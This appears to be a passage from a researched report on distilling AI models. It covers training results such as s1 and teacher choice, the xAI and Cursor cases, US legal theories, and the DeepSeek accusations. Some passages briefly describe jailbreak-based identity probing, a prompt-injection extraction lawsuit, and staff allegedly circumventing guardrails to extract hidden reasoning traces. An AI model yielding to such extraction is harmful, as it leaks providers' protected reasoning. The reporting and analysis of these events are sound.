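| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0% on AIME 2024 when the researchers tested it themselves.

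The extra thinking time came from a method called budget forcing. When s1 was about to stop reasoning, the researchers' program suppressed the marker that ends the trace and added the word "Wait", so the model carried on. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the "Wait" and found three. Repeating this raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so this was an increase from 15 correct answers to 17. Fine-tuning had earlier raised the number from 8 to 15. The gains levelled off at about six repetitions, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into loops.

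The choice of examples seemed to matter a great deal on AIME. The model scored 36.7% after training on 1,000 random examples, and 26.7% after training on 1,000 that the researchers chose only for variety, which was no better than before fine-tuning. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU hours and gave a score of 53.3%, solving one more problem than training on the selected 1,000. Selection hardly mattered on MATH500, a larger and easier set of maths problems, where all the versions scored between 90% and 93%.

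The researchers took more from Gemini than the 1,000 examples they kept. They generated traces for all 59,000 questions, then used the length of the traces to choose among them. An API provider would have seen tens of thousands of requests. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) tries to find good examples without sampling and filtering on that scale. On maths, training on 5,000 of its examples matched training on the much larger OpenThoughts dataset, with a 53-fold speedup.

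### The best model is not always the best teacher

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after s1's release, the model's score without extra thinking time rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. They also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher and got worse results than with R1, but published no figures for it.

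Guha and colleagues studied the choice of teacher more systematically, as part of more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they changed one step in preparing the data, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 itself scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance exam questions. The student averaged 44.2% across eight tests when trained on maths traces from QwQ, compared with 41.6% when trained on R1's.

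They also found that a developer doesn't need a very wide range of questions. Taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing 16, and asking the teacher the same question 16 times was an effective way to get more data. Training on their final dataset of 1.2 million examples raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 8% to 53%, 15 points above the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

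*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the result about teachers with 11 teachers and five students, using the same 5,000 maths problems for every pair. Four of the five students did better with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher than with R1, which has 671 billion parameters, though one did so by only 0.1 points. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than QwQ-32B on the maths tests, but its students scored 10 to 13 points lower than QwQ's.

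Their explanation is that a trace has to contain something new to the student without being too foreign to it. They measure this with the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{rank}_k}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the student gives to token $k$ of the trace, and $\mathrm{rank}_k$ is its place in the student's list of candidates. A low ratio is good. A token with a probability of 0.1 in third place has a ratio of 3/2.3, or 1.3. The student wouldn't normally write it, but it is among the likely options. A token with a probability of 0.8 in first place has a ratio of 4.5, and the student has little to learn from it. One with a probability of 0.001 in 200th place has a ratio of 29 and is probably too strange to be useful. Across the five students, the ranking of teachers by this ratio agreed closely with the ranking by results, with an average correlation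 of 0.86.

Three other papers from 2026 fit this explanation. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* compared two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to reason concisely. The student scored 59.0% with the ordinary teacher and 56.9% with the concise one, presumably because the shorter reasoning left out steps the student needed. *Beyond Imitation* tested suitability directly by giving a student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it could finish the rest. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a student with 0.6 billion parameters got the most useful guidance from correct solutions in its own style, while one with 1.7 billion could learn more from a larger model on one of the tests.

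A stronger teacher is still often the sensible choice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that a poor match between teacher and student doesn't always matter in practice, and that a stronger teacher's benefits can outweigh the mismatch, largely because more of its output is usable as training data. It recommends the better-performing teacher when the candidates differ substantially. A company choosing a model to distil can therefore reasonably start with test scores, but a closed American model with a small lead isn't necessarily a better source of traces than an open-weight one.

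### Learning from wrong answers

DeepSeek kept only correct reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues kept incorrect ones too, and by their own grading only 53.6% of their 1,000 solutions were right. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of filtering out bad answers, found no significant benefit, and skipped the step.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared student models trained only on correct solutions with students trained only on wrong ones. A small Qwen model attempted 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones for the training. On maths tests, the students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and improved 94.7% as much.

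The student models improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had been trained on. One solved about 13% of those problems before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions and 36.4% after training on correct ones. If it had mainly memorised the wrong solutions, its accuracy should have fallen.

Yu and colleagues argue that the student model learns to reason at length, which includes breaking a problem down, keeping a chain of steps going and building on earlier results. A single arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong but leaves most of that reasoning intact. The difficulty of the problems may also explain part of the effect. Wrong attempts come disproportionately from hard problems, and Guha and colleagues found that harder questions make better training data for programming, which may partly make up for the errors. Either way, a developer can apparently distil reasoning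 from problems whose answers nobody has checked.

### New ability, or ability the model already had

If students can learn from wrong solutions, the solutions probably aren't their main source of mathematical knowledge. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen's earlier training on trillions of tokens had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which counts s1 among its own results, presents this hypothesis as a finding of the experiment.

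There is good evidence for the idea. Yu and colleagues trained students only on problems the students could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and they still improved on other tests. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model's own traces were better training data for it than those of R1, a stronger model. DeepSeek also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, using one released before o1 to rule out earlier exposure to reasoning models' traces. After reinforcement learning without a teacher, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

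But activation can't be the whole explanation. If the examples only switched on an existing ability, it should hardly matter which model wrote them, yet replacing Gemini's traces with R1's nearly doubled s1's score on AIME 2025. Scores in the OpenThoughts experiments also kept rising as the training set grew well beyond 1,000 examples.

A few thousand traces may mostly bring out what a base model learned in earlier training, while hundreds of thousands may make up for some of what it lacks. When Yang and colleagues used 5,000 traces from R1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.3% on maths tests, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 28.1%. With DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes scored 55.5% and 50.4% on AIME 2024. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen specialised in maths.

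The price of distillation is therefore a poor measure of how much of an ability the student copied. Just $14 of computing produced a large improvement in s1 because Alibaba had already paid to train its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's experiment with the same base model comes closest to separating what the traces contributed from what the model could develop by itself. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning without a teacher, and 72.6% after training on R1's traces. By this measure the traces added about 26 points, though a longer run of reinforcement learning might have reduced the difference.

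## xAI and Cursor: what US companies do, and what the law forbids

Most distillation causes no dispute, because the developer owns the teacher or has a licence to train on its outputs. Meta, for example, announced in April 2025 that it had trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, an unreleased model about five times as large.

Some companies sell distillation as a service. Amazon made it a standard feature of its cloud platform Bedrock in 2025. The customer picks a teacher and a student and supplies sample requests, and Amazon's software collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them. Both models must come from the same family, so a customer could distil a large Claude model into a smaller one but not into a Llama model.

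Others train on the outputs of open-weight models. In July 2025 the American chipmaker Nvidia released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a set of reasoning models it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on solutions from DeepSeek's R1. R1's MIT License allowed this, but not every open licence does. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta has permitted this since Llama 3.1, released in 2024, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

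### What Musk said under oath

The best evidence that a US developer has trained on a US rival's model is Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI for abandoning its original non-profit mission. On 30 April 2026, during cross-examination in a federal court in California, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*, Musk answered that AI companies generally do that. Savitt said that this was a yes, and Musk replied, "Partly."

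WIRED's reporter wrote down the exchange in court, and other versions differ slightly. TechRound, citing The New York Times, gives the first answer as "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." Both versions include the word "partly."

Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way to develop its own. "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI," Musk said. Validation means checking a model's answers against another model's, for instance to find mistakes. It doesn't by itself train the model, so Musk was describing a less contentious practice than in his first answer.

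Taken at face value, the first answer means that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs to some extent. Musk gave no quantities or dates and named no models. He also did not say whether xAI bought the outputs through an API or got ChatGPT text another way, which affects whether it broke OpenAI's terms. Neither company immediately responded to WIRED's questions. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury later sided with OpenAI, but the case was about OpenAI's non-profit mission, and the verdict did not settle any question about distillation.

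Musk's claim that everyone does it is weaker evidence than his admission about xAI, because it makes xAI's conduct look ordinary. But others in the industry seem to believe it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports that tech workers widely assume American developers distil one another's models to avoid falling behind. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) mentions an earlier allegation that a prominent researcher left Google because the company was training on text from GPT-4. Google denied in 2023 that it had trained its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT data, and the researcher soon returned.

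US developers have also cut off each other's access to their models. Anthropic blocked OpenAI from its Claude coding models in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms, and later stopped xAI from using its models for coding. Neither step proves distillation, because a company can also break such terms in other ways.

### Cursor's Chinese base model

Anysphere, a San Francisco start-up valued at $29.3 billion, makes Cursor, a program for writing software with AI. The company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also depends on their models, so it has a strong reason to want its own. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2. VentureBeat lists its price as $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a seventh of what Cursor charged for the previous version.

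Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection after users noticed Kimi's name in technical details of its service and asked about it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports an estimate by Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, that about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. These shares don't measure how much of the model's ability came from Cursor's training, just as the $14 cost of s1's training run didn't measure how much of s1's ability came from Qwen.

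Moonshot lets anyone use and modify Kimi K2.5 under the MIT License, with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Critics asked why Cursor hadn't displayed it. But Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company with its own commercial licence. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an "authorized commercial partnership". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports criticism of Cursor's silence, not of copying without permission.

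Cursor started with parameters that Moonshot had published, so it did not have to extract anything. Someone who distils a closed model collects its answers under a contract that forbids using them for distillation, and may also have to hide who they are. Cursor had no need to hide from Moonshot, whatever it concealed from its customers.

In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) concludes from several such launches that labs in the two countries borrow from each other. Two House committees, including Homeland Security, sought documents and briefings from Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, during an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. Cursor may not need Moonshot's models for long. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it is training its own models from scratch on hardware belonging to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company,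 which in April obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

### Measuring distillation from outside

Cursor's users could identify the base model from a name in an internet address. Distillation leaves no such label, and outsiders usually have only the finished model to examine. A popular test is to ask the model who made it. If a Chinese model answers that it is Claude, many people take this as proof that its developer trained it on Claude's outputs.

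Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. The researchers, most of them at Chinese institutions, started with 50 questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" They combined these with jailbreaks, prompts meant to push a model out of its trained behaviour, and kept refining the prompts that worked. Another AI model then judged the replies. The strict score counted replies in which the model falsely identified itself as another known model.

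Of the eight models in the main comparison, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, all Chinese, gave the highest number of suspicious answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, a Chinese model from ByteDance, gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3's strict score was 25%, but it fell to 7% when the researchers excluded prompts that contained identifying words, which might have suggested the wrong answer.

The results for base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, better indicate what the test measures.

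| Model | Strict score, base version | Strict score, assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The highest score belongs to a model from Meta, and it exceeds the 25% of Qwen-Max, one of the three most suspicious models in the main comparison. Lee and colleagues point out that training data from the internet is likely to include other models' outputs. A base model can therefore pick up ChatGPT's self-descriptions without its developer ever sending ChatGPT a request. Further training then teaches the model its own name, and it mostly stops repeating those descriptions. This happens whether or not the developer used a rival's outputs, so a model that knows its own name may still have been trained on them.

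Microsoft's Phi-4 is an example of this second kind of error. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it did not have the highest score. It mostly replied that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI. The researchers suspect that Phi-4's developers deliberately cleaned up the data on the model's identity.

Of Qwen-Max's false identifications, 32% involved Claude, and some of the wording was strikingly similar to Claude's own, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. Stray web text is a less convincing explanation for the Claude identifications, because Claude is much less well known than ChatGPT. This is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how the Claude text got into the training data or how much there was.

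In the paper's other test, an AI judge compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's and gave an overall score of up to 5 for similarity in style, logic and content. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, compared with 3.74 for Claude and 3.63 for Llama. An older version of GPT-4o scored only 4.24. To validate the test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. On one set of prompts, its score rose from 3.55 after the first training pass to 4.22 after the third.

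So copying raises the score, but a high score doesn't prove copying, and the paper's own figures cast doubt on the test. The six small models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 scored between 3.24 and 3.78 for similarity to R1 on maths problems. On the same problems, Claude scored 4.11 for similarity to GPT-4o, higher than any of the six scored for similarity to the model they were distilled from.

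Even a perfect similarity test wouldn't show how a developer got the text. Louis Tompros, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, told Harvard Law Today that DeepSeek could have sent ChatGPT rapid queries or trained on collections of ChatGPT's answers openly available online. These two methods have different legal consequences, and an investigator would need the provider's logs or the developer's training files to tell them apart. Logs alone may not be enough. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a guide for lawyers, points out that a company can claim it collected the outputs to validate its model, not to train it. Both uses produce large numbers of structured requests.

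### Terms of use and contract law

OpenAI's terms, as Tishler quotes them, prohibit customers from using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models". In 2023, Alpaca's developers cited wording that covered models that "compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's business terms that year made exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for data-classifying models that the customer kept to itself. A shop could use outputs to train a program that sorts its emails, but not to train a general chatbot and sell it. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 prohibited using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models.

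Breach of contract is the obvious claim against a customer who trains a rival model anyway. The provider would have to show that the customer accepted the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused it a loss. Customers normally accept the terms when they open an account, so acceptance is fairly easy to prove if the provider can establish who was behind the account.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, nevertheless think these terms may be largely unenforceable, mainly because of a doctrine called pre-emption. In the United States, federal copyright law determines which texts people may copy freely, while state law governs contracts. If a company has no copyright in a text and uses a contract to stop people copying it, a court may rule that the contract creates a private copyright that Congress chose not to grant.

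Courts disagree about when copyright law pre-empts a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM under a licence for non-commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. Nobody has copyright in a telephone number, but the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law pre-empted a claim against Google by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, but its terms prohibited commercial copying, and it accused Google of displaying its transcriptions.

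Like Genius, a model provider is trying to control text it probably doesn't own. But it has a better argument than Genius, because a distiller has opened an account and used a paid service for a purpose it promised to avoid, not just copied a public page. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competition are likely to fare even worse in court than bans on harmful uses, and they also consider challenges under antitrust and unfair-competition law. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further and propose voiding problematic terms by law and penalizing companies that keep using unenforceable ones.

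LinkedIn's case against hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, suggests that a contract can protect data even without copyright. LinkedIn had no copyright in most of the profiles, but in 2022, after five years of litigation, a federal judge in California ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data automatically and having workers create false accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

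Half a million dollars would hardly deter a company developing a frontier model. Contract damages compensate for the provider's loss, and a distiller has normally paid the listed price for every token. The real loss would be future customers who choose the student model over the teacher, and their number would be hard to prove. A judge might order a company to stop using the outputs, but once it has released an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. A contract also binds only those who agree to it. Someone who trains on conversations that other people posted to ShareGPT may never have promised OpenAI anything about them.

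### Copyright when no person wrote the text

Copyright would be a much stronger protection because it binds everyone, not just customers. But US copyright covers only works with a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image whose copyright application named an AI system as the sole author. A person who substantially edits or arranges a model's text may have rights in their own contribution, but a model's raw answers to a hundred thousand maths problems have no human author.

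Henderson and Lemley see little basis for a provider to claim rights in its model's outputs. Several providers disclaim ownership of the outputs or even assign any rights in them to the user, while prohibiting the user from competing with them. If the outputs were copyrighted, the distiller might therefore own the copyright. The weights are no better a basis for a lawsuit, since a distiller doesn't copy them, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers them anyway.

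The doubt about copyright in model weights also affects open-weight developers. If nobody has copyright in a set of parameters, it is unclear what rights Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 grants, and Moonshot might struggle to enforce its naming condition against someone who simply downloaded the file.

ROSS Intelligence used case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival legal search tool. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that this was not fair use, the copyright exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The ruling may give providers only limited support, because the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November 2026 article in The Rio Times.

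The facts resemble distillation, since a company used a competitor's product to train a substitute for it. The legal position is different because people wrote Westlaw's summaries. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so it matters only if someone owns a copyright. OpenAI would lose on ownership, at least for unedited outputs. The ruling is more useful to publishers and authors who sue AI companies, though the distinction the court drew also limits how much it helps them.

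### Trade secrets in a product anyone can buy

Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Tishler has no doubt that a frontier model's weights and training methods qualify. Applying the law to distillation is difficult because a distiller takes neither. It buys answers the provider sells to the public, and federal law expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works.

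Tishler argues that a court could still rule against a distiller, citing *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). The defendants there used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was available to anyone, but the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that collecting them on that scale could be an improper way of acquiring the secret database behind them, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could." On this view, each of Claude's answers may be public while the ability behind them remains secret, and a company that gathers millions of answers takes that ability, which Anthropic never meant to sell.

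The analogy has weaknesses. The insurance website was meant for people looking up a few quotes, whereas an API is meant for requests from programs, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer discounts on large batches. The bot in *Compulife* collected actual entries from the database, while a student model only approximates its teacher's behaviour and contains none of its parameters. Tompros thought that rapid queries to ChatGPT would not be theft of trade secrets, though they might justify some other legal claim.

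A provider probably has a stronger legal claim to its model's hidden reasoning than to its final answers. Anthropic's policy of withholding Claude's reasoning traces looks like a reasonable step to keep them secret. A company that tricks Claude into revealing the original traces is taking something Anthropic doesn't sell. Anthropic would have a harder time claiming secrecy for a plausible reconstruction of the reasoning, which Claude writes on request.

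Tishler also considers a start-up that builds a product on an open model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from a closed one, without the start-up's involvement. Federal law extends liability to those who knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired a secret improperly, but it is unclear how that applies to weights anyone can download. Cursor could conceivably face this question, because Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude in February 2026, a month before Composer 2 appeared.

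### False accounts and computer-fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so it fits companies that create false accounts less well than its wording suggests. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for police work. The court held that he hadn't violated the act, because it covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not people who misuse access they have. By that reasoning, a paying customer who trains a competing model on the answers breaks a contract but doesn't commit computer fraud.

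A customer who returns after a ban is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop, and switched internet addresses to get around a block. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the company had violated the act. A provider would argue that a company it has banned, or one in a country it doesn't serve, was similarly barred and used false names to get in. The defence would reply that the provider's system accepted the account and the payment. The outcome could depend heavily on whether the provider had sent an explicit warning, as Facebook did.

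Henderson and Lemley expect limited help from this act and no more from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works and so raises the same ownership problem.

### Why the question has not reached a court

No model developer appears to have sued another company over distillation. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that none had done more than suspend accounts to enforce its terms, and suspected that developers knew their case was doubtful. Anthropic announced no lawsuits when it made its accusations in February 2026. In May, Tishler knew of no published decision that directly addressed the issue.

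The most similar lawsuits concern conduct other than training on a model's outputs. Rutgers University's institute for information law highlighted a February 2025 suit in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical of using prompt injection to extract data from its system. Prompt injection uses a request to trick an AI system into ignoring its instructions. OpenEvidence claimed misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract. xAI has also sued OpenAI over trade secrets, but that suit concerned a former xAI engineer. A federal judge dismissed it on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

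Developers also have practical reasons not to sue. A Chinese company with no assets in the United States could ignore a judgment. If the developer lost, a court would have publicly ruled that its terms are unenforceable, while at present the terms may still discourage cautious customers from breaking them and justify suspending accounts. The defendant could also demand documents about the developer's own training data.

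### The charge of double standards

That last risk is embarrassing because the companies that complain about distillation trained their models on other people's work, mostly without asking. Henderson and Lemley make this point about AI companies generally, saying that they scraped content from others and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. When Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies, many people online mocked it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic has also faced a case over collecting posts from Reddit.

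The companies answer that training on public text is fair use. Two judges in California accepted this argument in June 2025, although one of them warned that such copying will often be illegal. The settlement with the authors was about pirated copies. Anthropic also accepts distillation itself, but objects to false accounts, to companies evading its ban on use in China, and to the effect on US export controls.

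This position is legally consistent. Fair use is a defense to a copyright claim, so a company can rely on it while suing a customer for breach of contract. The position is less persuasive outside court. Many websites also have terms of use that prohibit automated collection. If anything, authors have the stronger claim, because Congress gave them a property right in their books, while a model provider probably has no such right in its outputs. The providers' complaint that rivals use their outputs to build substitutes also resembles Thomson Reuters's complaint against ROSS, and authors' complaint that chatbots trained on their books will flood the market with competing text.

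The double standard weakens the claim that distillation is theft in a way that ordinary AI training is not. It doesn't make false accounts acceptable, and it is irrelevant to whether a particular Chinese company used them. Henderson and Lemley think it would be mostly good if courts refused to enforce the terms, because such terms deter honest research and restrict competition. They admit that developers would then have even fewer ways to prevent harmful uses, and they would prefer that legislators, rather than individual companies, decide which uses to prohibit. Members of Congress have since proposed penalties for some kinds of unauthorised distillation.

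## DeepSeek and the first accusations, 2025 to early 2026

Distillation became a political subject in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released a month earlier. V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, just above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in maths. On an AIME exam held after R1's release, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.

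DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Investors had assumed that leading models would need ever larger numbers of expensive chips, and on 27 January they sold technology shares. Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, lost 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion, that day.

Commentators widely called the release a Sputnik moment, according to Just Security. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800 chips, which American rules allowed into China for only a few months in 2023. If its engineers had nearly caught up with OpenAI on those chips, the export controls looked weak and American spending on data centres looked excessive. If they had copied OpenAI's models, the American lead was safer than it seemed, but the technology was leaking through OpenAI's API. O'Brien and Chan (2025) noted that week in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* that the accusation could make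 people rethink the assumptions behind the panic.

### What the 5.6 million dollars covers

DeepSeek estimated its training costs by multiplying the hours its chips spent on training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The V3 figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek published R1's cost nine months later in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature*.

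| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1, starting from V3's base model | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The V3 total is the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek states in the report that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the total is based on chip hours, it also excludes salaries and any fees DeepSeek may have paid for another model's answers. The R1 total also leaves out preliminary experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

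*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models, cites the $5.576 million figure for V3 as an example of how developers usually report costs, and gives elapsed time instead. The models' developers had to repeat some stages to find good settings, and one stage that took 18 hours per run stretched over several days because the computers were unstable. A total for the final run doesn't show these repeated stages or delays.

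News outlets, including Neowin, compared the V3 figure with the $100 million that OpenAI had reportedly spent on GPT-4. But GPT-4 was almost two years older, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its costs, so the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

The chip hours themselves are believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves much computing. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, the version of the H800 sold outside China.

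Some people treated the low cost as a sign of copying. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, suggests that DeepSeek may have used Western models to shorten its training instead of relying on its own hardware. But about 96% of V3's chip hours went into learning from ordinary text. Answers collected from OpenAI would most naturally go into the last stage, which took 0.2% of the hours. If distillation saved DeepSeek money, it probably did so on research and on writing training examples, which the $5.6 million didn't include.

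### V3 calls itself ChatGPT

Public suspicion began within days of V3's release, when users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. TechCrunch's own tests, reprinted in EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, produced the same result. V3 described itself as a 2023 version of GPT-4 and, when asked about DeepSeek's API, gave instructions for using OpenAI's. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, posted that V3 had called itself ChatGPT in five of eight attempts.

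A model's confusion about its own identity is weak evidence of deliberate distillation. Lee and colleagues found the same confusion in base models from Meta and Alibaba, and Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro, when users asked in Chinese, had identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. That answer alone doesn't show that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

V3's training text ran to July 2024, late enough to include many ChatGPT answers from the web, so V3's replies can't show whether DeepSeek also bought answers from OpenAI. But V3's base model can't have learned o1's reasoning from the web, because OpenAI didn't release o1 until September 2024.

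### From Fox News to Congress

In late January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and its partner OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. In the passages quoted by 404 Media, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the activity could have broken OpenAI's terms, or that the group might have bypassed OpenAI's limits on how much data it could take. Neither company appears to have published the findings.

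David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further on Fox News on 28 January. According to *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*, an article on Telecoms.com, the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek's progress might involve intellectual property theft. Sacks said it was "possible" and that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he did not describe the evidence, and O'Brien and Chan found that OpenAI had not disclosed specifics either.

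Sacks also said that a student model can learn to mimic its teacher's reasoning. This was harder with o1, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning traces and showed users only a summary. A distiller could buy o1's finished answers, but would have had to trick the model into outputting the traces.

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China announced a bipartisan report that called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning outputs, and that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade other models' responses, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2025). CyberScoop reported that, according to people in the industry, DeepSeek staff had used aliases and international banking channels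 to buy "dozens" of accounts for leading American models. Tech Policy Press, covering the report, noted that experts disagreed about how DeepSeek had trained R1.

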